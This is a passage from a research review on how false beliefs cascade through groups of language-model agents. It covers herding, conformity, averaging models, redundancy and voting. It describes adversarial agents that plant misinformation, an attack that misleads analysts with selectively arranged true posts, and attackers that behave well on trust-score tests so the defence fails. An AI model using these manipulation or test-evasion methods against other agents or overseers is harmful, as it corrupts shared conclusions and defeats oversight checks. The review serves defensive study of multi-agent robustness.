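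In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) planted errors without making any agent dishonest. They gave one or more of three agents a false background passage about a question, then had all three debate the question for up to five turns. Two other models had judged the passages misleading. When one agent received such a passage, it gave the intended wrong answer in its first message in only 30 to 64 percent of debates, so the passage often failed to convince even the agent that read it.

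Over the following turns, the groups converged without drifting towards the wrong answer. Agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent adopted its answer no more often than that of another peer they disagreed with. It influenced others mainly because it disagreed more often and sometimes spoke last. Others adopted its answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first.

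These two figures probably differ because they describe agents at different stages. If the misinformed agent speaks first, the others have heard its answer once before they state their disagreement, but if it speaks last, they haven't. If so, an agent that has rejected a claim once seems much less likely to accept it the second time, whereas under the one-contact view the chance stays the same. This would also help explain the plateaus in Huang and colleagues' groups.

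The debate did little to protect the groups from a single misinformed agent. Becker and colleagues compared each group with three separate answers from the same model, one of which it wrote after reading the false passage. The majority of these answers was at least as accurate as the debate, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points more accurate than a debate that ended in a vote. The groups resisted the error mainly because the other two agents outnumbered the misinformed one.

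Discussion was more useful when two or all three agents had read the passage. For two of the three models, debate was then up to 24 points more accurate than a majority vote over separate answers. Nobody had given these agents the right answer, so the correction probably came from what the models already knew. Even so, a group in which all three agents had read the passage ended up less accurate than a single agent that hadn't read it.

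True information could also spread more easily than false information. On a test of common sense, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage produced only 25 to 28 percent of the harm from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, where one model showed no gap. In the groups that had to locate an object, however, agents adopted the lie more readily than the truthful testimony it replaced. The herding view can explain both results, because agents had private knowledge to help them recognise the truth in the first experiment but lacked it in the second.

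### Comparing the speeds

The table brings together the main experiments. It also includes Yu and colleagues' fully connected groups.

| Experiment | Agents and topology | Kind of claim | Who starts with it | Length | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, chains | 4, chain | Outdated project notice | First agent | One pass through the team | One agent at a time, to 89% or 100% |
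| Xie and colleagues, stars | 4, star | Same notice | Hub | Several steps | Sudden jump, to 100% |
| Xie and colleagues, stars | 4, star | Same notice | One worker | Several steps | 10% or 16% |
| Xie and colleagues, meshes | 3, mesh | Same notice | First agent | Several steps | 100% within about 3 steps |
| Huang and colleagues | 10, shared chat | False answer to a factual question | 3 attackers | 16 rounds | 61% of honest agents, about four-fifths of it by round 4 |
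| Yu and colleagues | 6, mesh | False claim | 1 attacker | 10 rounds | 84% of honest agents |
| *When Truth Is Distributed* | 5, mesh | False report of a location | 1 liar | Testimony and 3 rounds | False majority in just over 40% of runs |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | 18 to 42, social network | Debatable policy statement | 1 persuader | 10 rounds | 22% to 83% of agents moved towards it |
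| Becker and colleagues | 3, shared debate | False background passage | 1 misinformed agent | Up to 5 turns | No drift towards the error |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | 3, chain | Models' own mistakes | Usually the first agent | 2 handovers | Error score fell from 0.42 to 0.27 |

The rounds in this table are not directly comparable. Four rounds of Huang and colleagues' chat contain 40 messages, while three messages may have been enough to spread the claim to every agent in the mesh teams. An agent in that chat can also read the claim from three attackers in one round, whereas the second agent in a chain has read it in only one agent's output.

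The last column also mixes different quantities. A change of 0.1 in an agent's stance doesn't mean the agent adopted the belief, and a falling error score doesn't measure how many agents relied on a particular error. The hub and worker experiments give only the final spread, so it's unclear whether a worker's claim was still spreading slowly when the run ended. It's also unclear from Yu and colleagues' final figure when coverage passed 80 percent.

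Researchers could fix most of this by recording, for each run, when each agent first adopted the claim, how many times it had read the claim by then, and from how many sources. Takeover times would then be comparable across designs, as long as the analysis included runs without a takeover. The same records would help distinguish the three accounts.

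## Whether language-model herds correct themselves and whether capability helps

Runs of 16 rounds or fewer show how a false belief takes hold, but not whether the group would later recover. A group can recover if later agents trust their own evidence over the majority. More capable models might do this more often because they know more and reason better, or less often because they pay closer attention to what others have said and write reasons that other agents find harder to reject. Experiments from 2026 support both possibilities.

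### From the Music Lab to language models

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published the Music Lab experiment, in which people listened to unfamiliar songs online and could download the ones they liked. In the "independent world", participants could not see anyone else's choices. In eight other worlds, they saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds had the same 48 songs and started with no downloads. One version of the experiment showed the songs in a random grid, and another listed them with the most downloaded at the top. Songs that were popular early attracted more downloads in both versions, and the ordered list strengthened the effect.

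Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could know them from training, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four songs to recommend.

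Each model was tested in 17 separate worlds. The independent world had 1,440 agents, and the other 16 had 720 each. In eight of these 16, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the titles were also sorted from most to least recommended (strong influence). Agents acted one at a time and exchanged no messages.

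The researchers used two measures of how far the herds strayed. Divergence compares each song's share of the recommendations in an influence world with its share in the independent world. It is zero if the shares are identical, and it rises most when songs that few agents chose independently become hits. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all songs and all pairs of worlds. For example, a song that gets 10 percent of the recommendations in one world and 2 percent in another adds a difference of 8 percentage points to the average. A high value means that the same model can produce different hits from the same songs.

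### Early choices and later popularity

Once agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations diverged from the ones it made independently. The average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason step by step before answering diverged about two to three times as far as those that do. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, and Gemma 3 4B more than eight times as much.

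Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether early choices or independent appeal better predicted a song's success. The table shows the correlations (1 is a perfect match) for people and five of the models under strong influence.

| Population | First 30 participants' choices and later popularity | Independent appeal and popularity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.86 | 0.83 |
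| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.12 |

The first 30 agents' choices were the better predictor of the later ranking in all 13 models under strong influence and in 12 under weak influence. For Gemma 3 4B, those choices almost completely determined that ranking, whatever the songs were like. The result means much less for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, where both correlations are high, because their first 30 agents probably chose songs the model would have favoured anyway.

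To look for self-correction, the researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which half was closer to the independent world's ranking. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. Among models, which half was closer varied by model and by world, and under strong influence the average change from the earlier half to the later was close to zero.

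This test is less informative about herds that never strayed far, because they had little to correct. It also can't show whether the models' herds would have recovered in a longer run. One likely obstacle to recovery is that agents chose which lyrics to read from titles and counts alone, so a good song that nobody opened could not recover. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell.

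More capable models diverged less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general index of capability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the second narrowly missed statistical significance. The high scorers were mostly reasoning models, so the comparison can't separate reasoning from other kinds of capability. Size alone did not reliably help in the Gemma 3 family, which did not use reasoning. Under strong influence, the correlation between independent appeal and popularity was 0.12 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.43 for 12 billion and 0.18 for 27 billion.

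Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics, sampled exactly four and made recommendations. A fair comparison would require people to do the agents' version of the task. Another difference is that people favoured songs near the top of a list even when its order was random. Some of their herding under strong influence may therefore have come from list position rather than popularity, which would make people look more like the models than they are.

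### Larger models that almost always agree

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that larger models make cascades worse. They had chains of four agents decide on 5,760 invented credit applications. The agents acted as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent's decision was final.

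In chains of small models, agents agreed about 90 percent of the time, and later agents corrected about 20 percent of errors. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, agents agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected less than 0.1 percent of errors. The researchers conclude that deliberation among large models is mostly an illusion.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that agents copied one another, since instances of the same model often reach the same decision independently. Changing the order of the four roles gives better evidence.

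| Model | Lowest approval rate in any order | Highest approval rate in any order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |

For the larger model, at least 1,250 of the 5,760 applications must have had different outcomes in the two most extreme orders, so the agents must have influenced one another. But the order mattered far more for the small model, which contradicts Bajaj and colleagues' statement that this sensitivity does not shrink with scale. The main text gives narrower ranges, but they also shrink, from about 28 points for the small model to about 14 for the larger one.

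The small models' disagreements therefore did not make their decisions more dependable. The 20 percent correction rate also does not count correct decisions that later agents overturned. The large models' failure to correct errors is still worrying, because a chain of four agents that never changes the first decision is hardly better than one agent. But all the models in this experiment are old, and none used the kind of reasoning that seems to have helped in the song experiment.

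### When reasoning leads to the false conclusion

Reasoning may even make an agent easier to mislead if someone has chosen the evidence carefully. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that spreads false rumours about real news events using only true posts. One agent wrote a misleading story from true details, another cut it into posts and arranged them to suggest a false connection, and a third checked whether the result was persuasive. Separate accounts then published the posts. An honest analyst agent read them among ordinary posts and had to work out what had happened.

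On average, the analysts accepted the false conclusion in more than 70 percent of cases. The researchers report that stronger reasoning made models more susceptible, but their results are mixed.

| Comparison | Less capable or without reasoning training | More capable or with reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, without and with reasoning training | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 14B, without and with reasoning training | 71.9% | 76.8% |
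| GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 | 85.5% | 65.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku | 91.5% | 42.4% |

Asking two of the open models to reason step by step raised the rate by another 3 to 5 points, but that test covered only one news event. The large drop among the Claude models suggests that newer models are harder to fool in this way. *Lying with Truths* attributes the difference to the stronger safety training of commercial models, which is possible, but the experiment did not test this.

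Each of these analysts read the posts without seeing the others' conclusions, so they did not form a herd. The cascade came afterwards, when a majority vote or a separate AI judge used several analysts' reports to decide what was true. This step accepted the false conclusion more than 60 percent of the time. The judge could read the original posts but did only slightly better than the vote, so checking the evidence again is not much of a safeguard when the evidence is misleading.

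### A thousand agents with nothing to decide

The clearest evidence that capable models follow majorities comes from a task with no right answer. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly gave each agent one of two arbitrary options, then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it the other agents' current choices and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't tell agents to agree, and they had no memory of earlier choices.

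Let m be the share of agents choosing option A minus the share choosing option B. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing A closely followed

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[1+\tanh(c\,m)\bigr]$$

where c is the majority force, the strength of an agent's tendency to follow the majority. At c = 0, the agent chooses at random. As c grows, even a small majority becomes decisive.

Whether a group can reach full agreement depends on both c and the number of agents, n. In a group that almost entirely agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of about $e^{-2c}$. The expected number of such deviations among n agents stays below one if

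$$c > \frac{\ln n}{2}$$

The threshold is a majority force of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size, much as in a gossip protocol. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could reach agreement with up to about 30 agents running Llama 3 70B, 80 running GPT-4o and 1,000 running GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tested.

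These results received wide coverage in August 2026, after *Science Advances* published the study. Öz (2026) pointed out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the agents had no correct answer to find and that none had information the others lacked. Following the majority could not make them wrong, so the experiment shows that capable models can agree in large groups, but not that they would give up a correct belief to do so.

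### Groups stuck on an opinion they would not have chosen

A later study used options that the models did have preferences about. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels, or cats against dogs. They added the model's own preference, h, to the formula:

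$$P(A) = \frac{1}{2}\bigl[1+\tanh\bigl(c(m+h)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Suppose agents have a mild preference for A, with h = 0.2, but 45 of 50 currently choose B. If c is 1.5, an agent that chooses again has a 14 percent chance of picking A. That is higher than the 10 percent who choose A now, so support for A grows until about 97 percent of the group choose it. If c is 3, the chance is only 3 percent, so the group moves further towards B and stays there. A group with the same preference can therefore recover or stay stuck, depending on how strongly its agents follow the majority.

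For c above 1, a group always escapes in this model if its preference is stronger than

$$h_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{c}} - \frac{1}{c}\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{c}}$$

This critical value is 0.14 when c is 1.5 and 0.43 when c is 3. The researchers tested the prediction by starting groups with 95 percent of agents on the side the model did not favour. The prediction correctly identified which groups would recover. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

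A temporary attack can also leave a group stuck with a new opinion. On one gender policy question, a group of 50 agents switched to the opposite opinion after researchers added 35 agents that never changed their position, and it kept that opinion after the 35 left. A strong enough preference can survive such an attack, though. On renewable energy, the group returned to its original opinion even after researchers had added 225 of these agents.

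De Marzo and colleagues warn that the problem will probably get worse as models become more capable, but their evidence is thin. In three model families, the larger model tended to have a higher majority force, but the difference was large only in Qwen 2.5. In the other two families, the larger model also had slightly stronger preferences, which makes escape easier. The researchers ran all the models with reasoning off or at its minimum, and the agents saw only the names of the opinions others supported, without reasons.

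### Do the findings conflict?

The experiments asked agents to do different things, and this explains much of the apparent disagreement.

| Experiment | What agents decided | What they saw | More capable or larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Which songs to recommend | Counts | Strayed less from independent choices |
| Bajaj and colleagues | Whether to approve credit | Decisions and reasons | Agreed more, but order mattered less |
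| Hu and colleagues | What happened in the news | True but misleading posts | Harder to fool in some families, easier in others |
| De Marzo and colleagues, 2024 | Which of two arbitrary options to pick | Others' choices | Followed the majority more |
| De Marzo and colleagues, 2026 | Which opinion to support | Others' choices | Followed the majority more, clearly so in one family |

When agents have no evidence, a better model may follow the majority more closely because it reads the list of choices more accurately. When they have evidence, it may rely on the majority less because it understands the evidence better. Both patterns fit the herding view, in which agents copy others when their own signals are weak. The same model can also conform much more in one situation than in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed fairly close to its own taste in songs, but in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*,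 its agents failed to oppose a norm publicly 89.5 percent of the time. Their instructions said that they privately opposed the norm, but also told them to fit in. Across the eight models in that study, conformity was not linked to capability, and it remained common when the pressure to conform was removed from the instructions.

Tests on newer models also suggest that the kind of answer affects how much models conform. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, sentences with a missing word. They collected each model's own answers, then asked it to choose between its favourite word and an alternative that up to ten invented participants had all chosen. With ten participants, models chose the alternative 49 percentage points more often on average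 if they had sometimes used that word themselves. The increase was 30 points if they had never used the word but it was close in meaning to their favourite, and there was no increase if it was far in meaning.

These models often switched between acceptable answers to follow the crowd, but hardly ever switched to a clearly wrong one. False beliefs that spread among agents usually sound plausible, so this result is reassuring only about obvious falsehoods. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, but did not test, that an attacker could lead a model away from its original answer in small, plausible steps. Their models saw invented answers only once, so a herd had no chance to grow or correct itself.

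Reasoning also seems to help most when a model can work out the answer. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), step-by-step reasoning cut conformity from 13.3 to 6.7 percent, but each model still conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that reasoning made models better at both keeping correct answers and accepting corrections, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer.

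### A test that could settle the dispute

The main difficulty is separating how much a model knows from how readily it follows others. A stronger model could look more independent because the questions are easier for it. Researchers could avoid this by giving each model its own set of questions, chosen so that it answers 70 percent correctly when working alone. They could test the newest model from each major developer alongside an older one, with reasoning on and off where possible.

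Thirty agents would answer each question in turn. The researchers would plant a wrong answer as the first three responses in half the groups and the correct answer in the other half. Later agents would see either a count of earlier answers or the answers with reasons. Some questions should have answers a model can derive, and others should depend on documents only some agents have.

If the last ten agents are right about 70 percent of the time after a wrong start, the group has recovered to the accuracy of agents working alone. The experiment also needs groups with a correct start, because agents that ignore everyone would recover from a wrong start but gain nothing from a correct one. With 200 groups per condition, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of 15 percentage points, even if every group ended up entirely right or entirely wrong.

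If newer models recover more often at equal accuracy, they resist a mistaken crowd better. If they recover equally often, their advantage in other experiments probably came from knowing more and would disappear on questions they found hard. If they recover less often, and especially if this happens only when agents see reasons, then Bajaj and colleagues are probably right that capable models persuade one another too easily.

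## Whether adding agents slows a cascade

Developers who can't rely on their agents to resist a mistaken majority can add redundancy by putting more agents into the discussion, collecting more independent answers, or requiring agents to hear a claim from several sources before accepting it. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee another. For example, thirty copies of the same model may provide barely more than one independent answer.

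### Averaging with one stubborn agent

Xie and colleagues' transmission model predicts that a false claim takes over a larger mesh sooner, but it assumes that agents who reject the claim have no influence on the others. In averaging models, every agent that disagrees moves the others' beliefs toward its own.

Morris DeGroot proposed the best-known averaging model in 1974. Each agent has a belief between 0 and 1, which here is its confidence in the false claim. In every round, it replaces that belief with a weighted average of the whole group's:

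$$b_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much agent i trusts agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen described a model in which agents stay partly anchored to their first opinion, $s_i$:

$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma s_i + (1-\gamma)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)$$

With an anchoring γ of 0, this is DeGroot's model. With γ at 1, the agent never changes its mind.

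Suppose that one of n agents is an attacker whose belief is always 1. The honest agents start at 0, and each gives equal weight to every agent, including itself. Without anchoring, their belief after t rounds is

$$b(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^t$$

which approaches 1 however large the group is. With anchoring, it settles at

$$b^* = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma n}$$

| Agents, including the attacker | Rounds until honest belief passes 80%, no anchoring | Final honest belief, anchoring of 0.2 |
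|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 16 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 48 | 0.12 |

Without anchoring, adding agents only delays takeover, and doubling the size of the group roughly doubles the time it takes. With a little anchoring, adding agents can prevent takeover. If an agent adopts the claim once its belief passes 0.5, all the honest agents in the anchored group of three adopt it, but none in the anchored group of five do.

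The damage depends on the share of agents that are attackers. Two attackers among ten agents do as much damage as one among five. So adding agents won't help if each new agent is as likely to be compromised as the existing ones, which could happen if they all read the same poisoned document.

Extra agents must also say that they disagree if they are to slow a cascade. In the model, every agent reveals its belief in every round, but in Huang and colleagues' chats, agents that knew the truth often left the false claim unchallenged. A silent agent may do little to reduce an attacker's influence.

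### How well averaging describes language models

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to discussions among groups of four to eight agents, including one attacker. They tested six language models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on choosing a software tool. Each agent answered alone and then discussed the question for ten rounds, reporting in each round how likely it thought each option was. The attacker had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut its peers.

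The fitted model explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' beliefs, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to the discussion up to round 7, it still explained 77 to 97 percent of the variation in rounds 8 to 10. This second test is easier than it sounds. Most discussions had settled before round 10, so a forecast of almost no change would often have been right. Asking the agents for probabilities in every round may also have encouraged the gradual shifts that an averaging model describes well.

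The researchers also show mathematically that in any connected group without anchoring, a single agent that never changes its belief brings all the others to its view, even if they give it very little weight. With anchoring, the outcome depends on where that agent sits in the network. They measured attack success as the share of honest agents that started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. In groups of six, attack success was 65 percent with the attacker at the hub of a star, 33 percent in a mesh and 24 percent with the attacker at the edge of a star. The model predicts the same order.

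Abedini and colleagues derive three ways to protect a group, each with a drawback. The simplest is to add honest agents, which requires more computing. Going from four agents to eight generally reduced attack success, but helped least when the attacker was the hub. This follows from their formulas, in which a worker that reads only the hub gives it the same weight however many other workers there are. With an anchoring of 0.2, a hostile hub brings every worker's belief to 0.8 in a group of any size.

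Adding agents also doesn't reduce an attacker's influence if the attacker keeps a fixed share of everyone's attention, perhaps by writing the longest or most confident messages. If that share is 20 percent, the honest agents' belief settles at about 0.44 in a mesh of any size, the same as in the group of five above. The table's figures for larger groups therefore depend on agents spreading their attention evenly.

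Another option is to make honest agents more stubborn, for example by telling them to examine a peer's claim critically before accepting it. This can stop them from agreeing when they should, and an honest agent that is stubborn and wrong will pull the group towards its mistake. In the experiments, making honest agents more persuasive gave the most consistent protection. Neither trait helped Ministral-3-14B much, possibly because such a small model did not consistently behave as its instructions described.

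The third option is to give the attacker's messages less weight. The researchers gave agents ten test questions with known answers, calculated a trust score for each agent and showed that score beside the agent's messages. The table shows how often attacks succeeded with this defence, and how often they succeeded when an attacker deliberately answered the test questions correctly.

| Model | No defence | Trust scores from the test | Attacker behaves well during the test | Same attacker, scores also updated later |
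|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

When the attacker could recognise the test, fixed trust scores were worse than no defence. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions undid much of the damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they had when the attacker was ordinary and there was no defence. The method also needs someone who knows the answers to some of the questions, and agents told to follow trusted peers might ignore a low-scoring agent that is right.

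All these results measure how far the false belief had spread after ten rounds. The researchers did not report how long takeover took in groups of different sizes, so their data are stronger evidence that extra agents protect a group than that they slow a successful cascade.

### How many independent answers a group has

Extra agents can also help by catching one another's mistakes, but only if they make different ones. The average of n independent answers has 1/n of the variance of a single answer. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The group is then worth

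$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent answers. Eight agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as about 1.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, points out that this number can never exceed 1/r, however many judges there are.

| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 8 agents | 30 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 | 30 | none |
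| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The effective number measures variance and does not directly give the chance that a majority is right. Suppose nine agents are each right 70 percent of the time. If they are independent, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. If they all give one shared answer on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, their errors correlate at 0.5 and the majority is right 80 percent of the time. Adding agents could never raise the majority's accuracy above 85 percent, because the group depends on a single answer for half the questions.

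*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that when one model answers each question repeatedly and the majority answer is used, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. If the model usually gets a question wrong, asking it more times makes a wrong majority more likely.

Using models from different companies helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced matches 33 and 13 percent of the time. More accurate models made more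 similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A group of the best available models may therefore make fewer errors but be less able to catch the ones that remain.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent votes, and the first five alone were worth almost 2.0. A majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases.

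Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators, and a third of the sentences were drawn from those people disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings. But differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap, and the panel was again worth about two votes on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

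In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the outputs of five models correlated at about 0.52, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. That figure probably understates their value as checkers, because outputs also correlate when models agree on the right answer.

### What discussion does to independence

Discussion can remove much of the independence among agents' answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reports experiments in which up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered alone and then revised their answers twice. On difficult math word problems, when 30 agents read one another's answers, their final answers were about as diverse as 1.8 independent answers. When each agent reread only its own answer, the figure was about 6. On two multiple-choice tests, the figure for 30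 debating agents was about 1.2, but on one of these tests the agents had agreed almost completely before debating.

Low diversity isn't a failure if the agents agree because they are right, and on the mathematics problems more agents corrected an error than picked one up. But most of this improvement seems to have come from taking a second look. Agents that reread their own answer, or saw irrelevant answers to other questions, improved about as much as agents that saw their peers' work. Of the changes the researchers tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on diversity.

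Their theory also predicts that reading four peers in one round has about the same effect on agreement as reading one peer in each of four rounds, and their measurements came close to this. Adding agents to a chat where everyone reads everyone should therefore lead to agreement in fewer rounds. The agents converge on whichever answer is most common, so a larger group should settle sooner on the correct answer if most agents start out right, and on a shared mistake if they don't.

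### Voting without discussion

If agents answer separately and then vote, a false claim can't cascade among them. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared this kind of voting with debates among five agents on seven sets of questions. In the debates, every agent saw all the others' answers from the previous round. The figures below are average accuracies.

| Model | One agent | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Vote without debate |
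|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

Voting was more accurate than debate on average for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The size of voting's advantage depends heavily on the arithmetic test, where Qwen's vote was right 99 percent of the time and its two-round debate 76 percent. Across the other six sets, the two methods were practically tied for Qwen, at 73.2 percent for the vote and 73.4 percent for the debate, while Llama's vote still led by about 2.5 points.

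Choi and colleagues explain the weak results of debate with a model in which each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer. The agent chooses answers with probabilities proportional to its tallies, and adds one to the matching tally whenever it reads a peer's answer. Suppose an agent has a tally of 7 for the right answer and 3 for a wrong one, and reads answers from four peers that are each right 70 percent of the time. On average, its tallies rise to 9.8 and 4.2, so its chance of answering correctly is still 70 percent. The process is a martingale, meaning that a single debate may drift towards either answer but average accuracy does not change.

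If one of the four peers is an attacker that always gives the wrong answer, the expected gain for the right answer falls to 2.1 points. The agent's belief in that answer drops to 65 percent after one round and keeps falling on average.

The result follows from the assumption that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* gives a reason to doubt this. An agent with a correct step in its reasoning can give its peers an argument they can check, and if they do, debate should favour the truth. The results for arithmetic are hard to reconcile with this idea, since arithmetic is among the easiest things to check.

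Choi and colleagues also tried to keep agents from abandoning right answers. When software locked in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it, accuracy after five rounds rose to 83 percent, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. In a more practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This rule raised two-round accuracy from 73 to 76 percent, slightly below the plain vote, and it would also protect a false belief once most agents held it.

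Voting works only when agents can answer on their own. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, most agents had too little evidence to answer before they communicated. An immediate vote would have stopped both the lie and the truth from spreading.

### Answering before looking

A compromise is to have agents commit to an answer before they talk. The herding models suggest that the first answers matter most, and *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) shows that this holds even if agents keep receiving new evidence. In the paper's model, every agent gets a new private signal each round, makes a choice and sees what everyone else chose.

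The speed of learning here is how quickly the chance of a mistake shrinks over time t. For one agent working alone, that chance eventually falls roughly as $e^{-rt}$, where r depends on the quality of the signals (and is not the correlation above). If n agents share all their signals, it falls as $e^{-nrt}$, so they learn n times as fast. If the agents see only one another's choices and the signals follow a normal distribution, then in the long run even a thousand of them learn more slowly than four that share all their signals, and adding more agents never lifts the speed above that limit.

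The bottleneck comes from what Harel and colleagues call rational groupthink. Once all the agents have settled on a wrong answer, each new round of agreement looks like more evidence for it. Eventually, every agent's own signals are likely to point to the right answer, but each still goes along with the others. The agents do this without trying to conform, by reasoning correctly from what they can see.

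Adding agents makes a wrong consensus less likely if each new agent has an independent signal as good as everyone else's. As such a group grows, the chance of a correct choice in any given round after the first approaches certainty. But if developers split the same total evidence among more agents, almost all of them follow the first round's majority for many rounds. In one example, that majority is right at most 84 percent of the time, while agents that shared their signals would be right about 98 percent of the time by the fourth round.

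Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, examined the effect of making some people choose early, as "guinea pigs" for everyone else. The table below illustrates this effect in the binary herding model, with signals that are right 70 percent of the time. Some agents answer without seeing one another's answers, and the rest then choose in turn after reading those answers. In the last column, one of the early agents is an attacker that always gives the wrong answer, and no other agent suspects it.

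| Agents that answer before looking | Herds that are wrong, all agents honest | Herds that are wrong, one early attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 74% |
| 3 | 18% | 42% |
| 5 | 14% | 29% |
| 9 | 9% | 17% |

Having some agents answer before they see the others' answers helps most against a planted claim, because an attacker that speaks first no longer influences the next few agents. The drawbacks are small. An agent that answers this way is slightly less likely to be right than one that sees earlier answers first, and the others have to wait for its answer.

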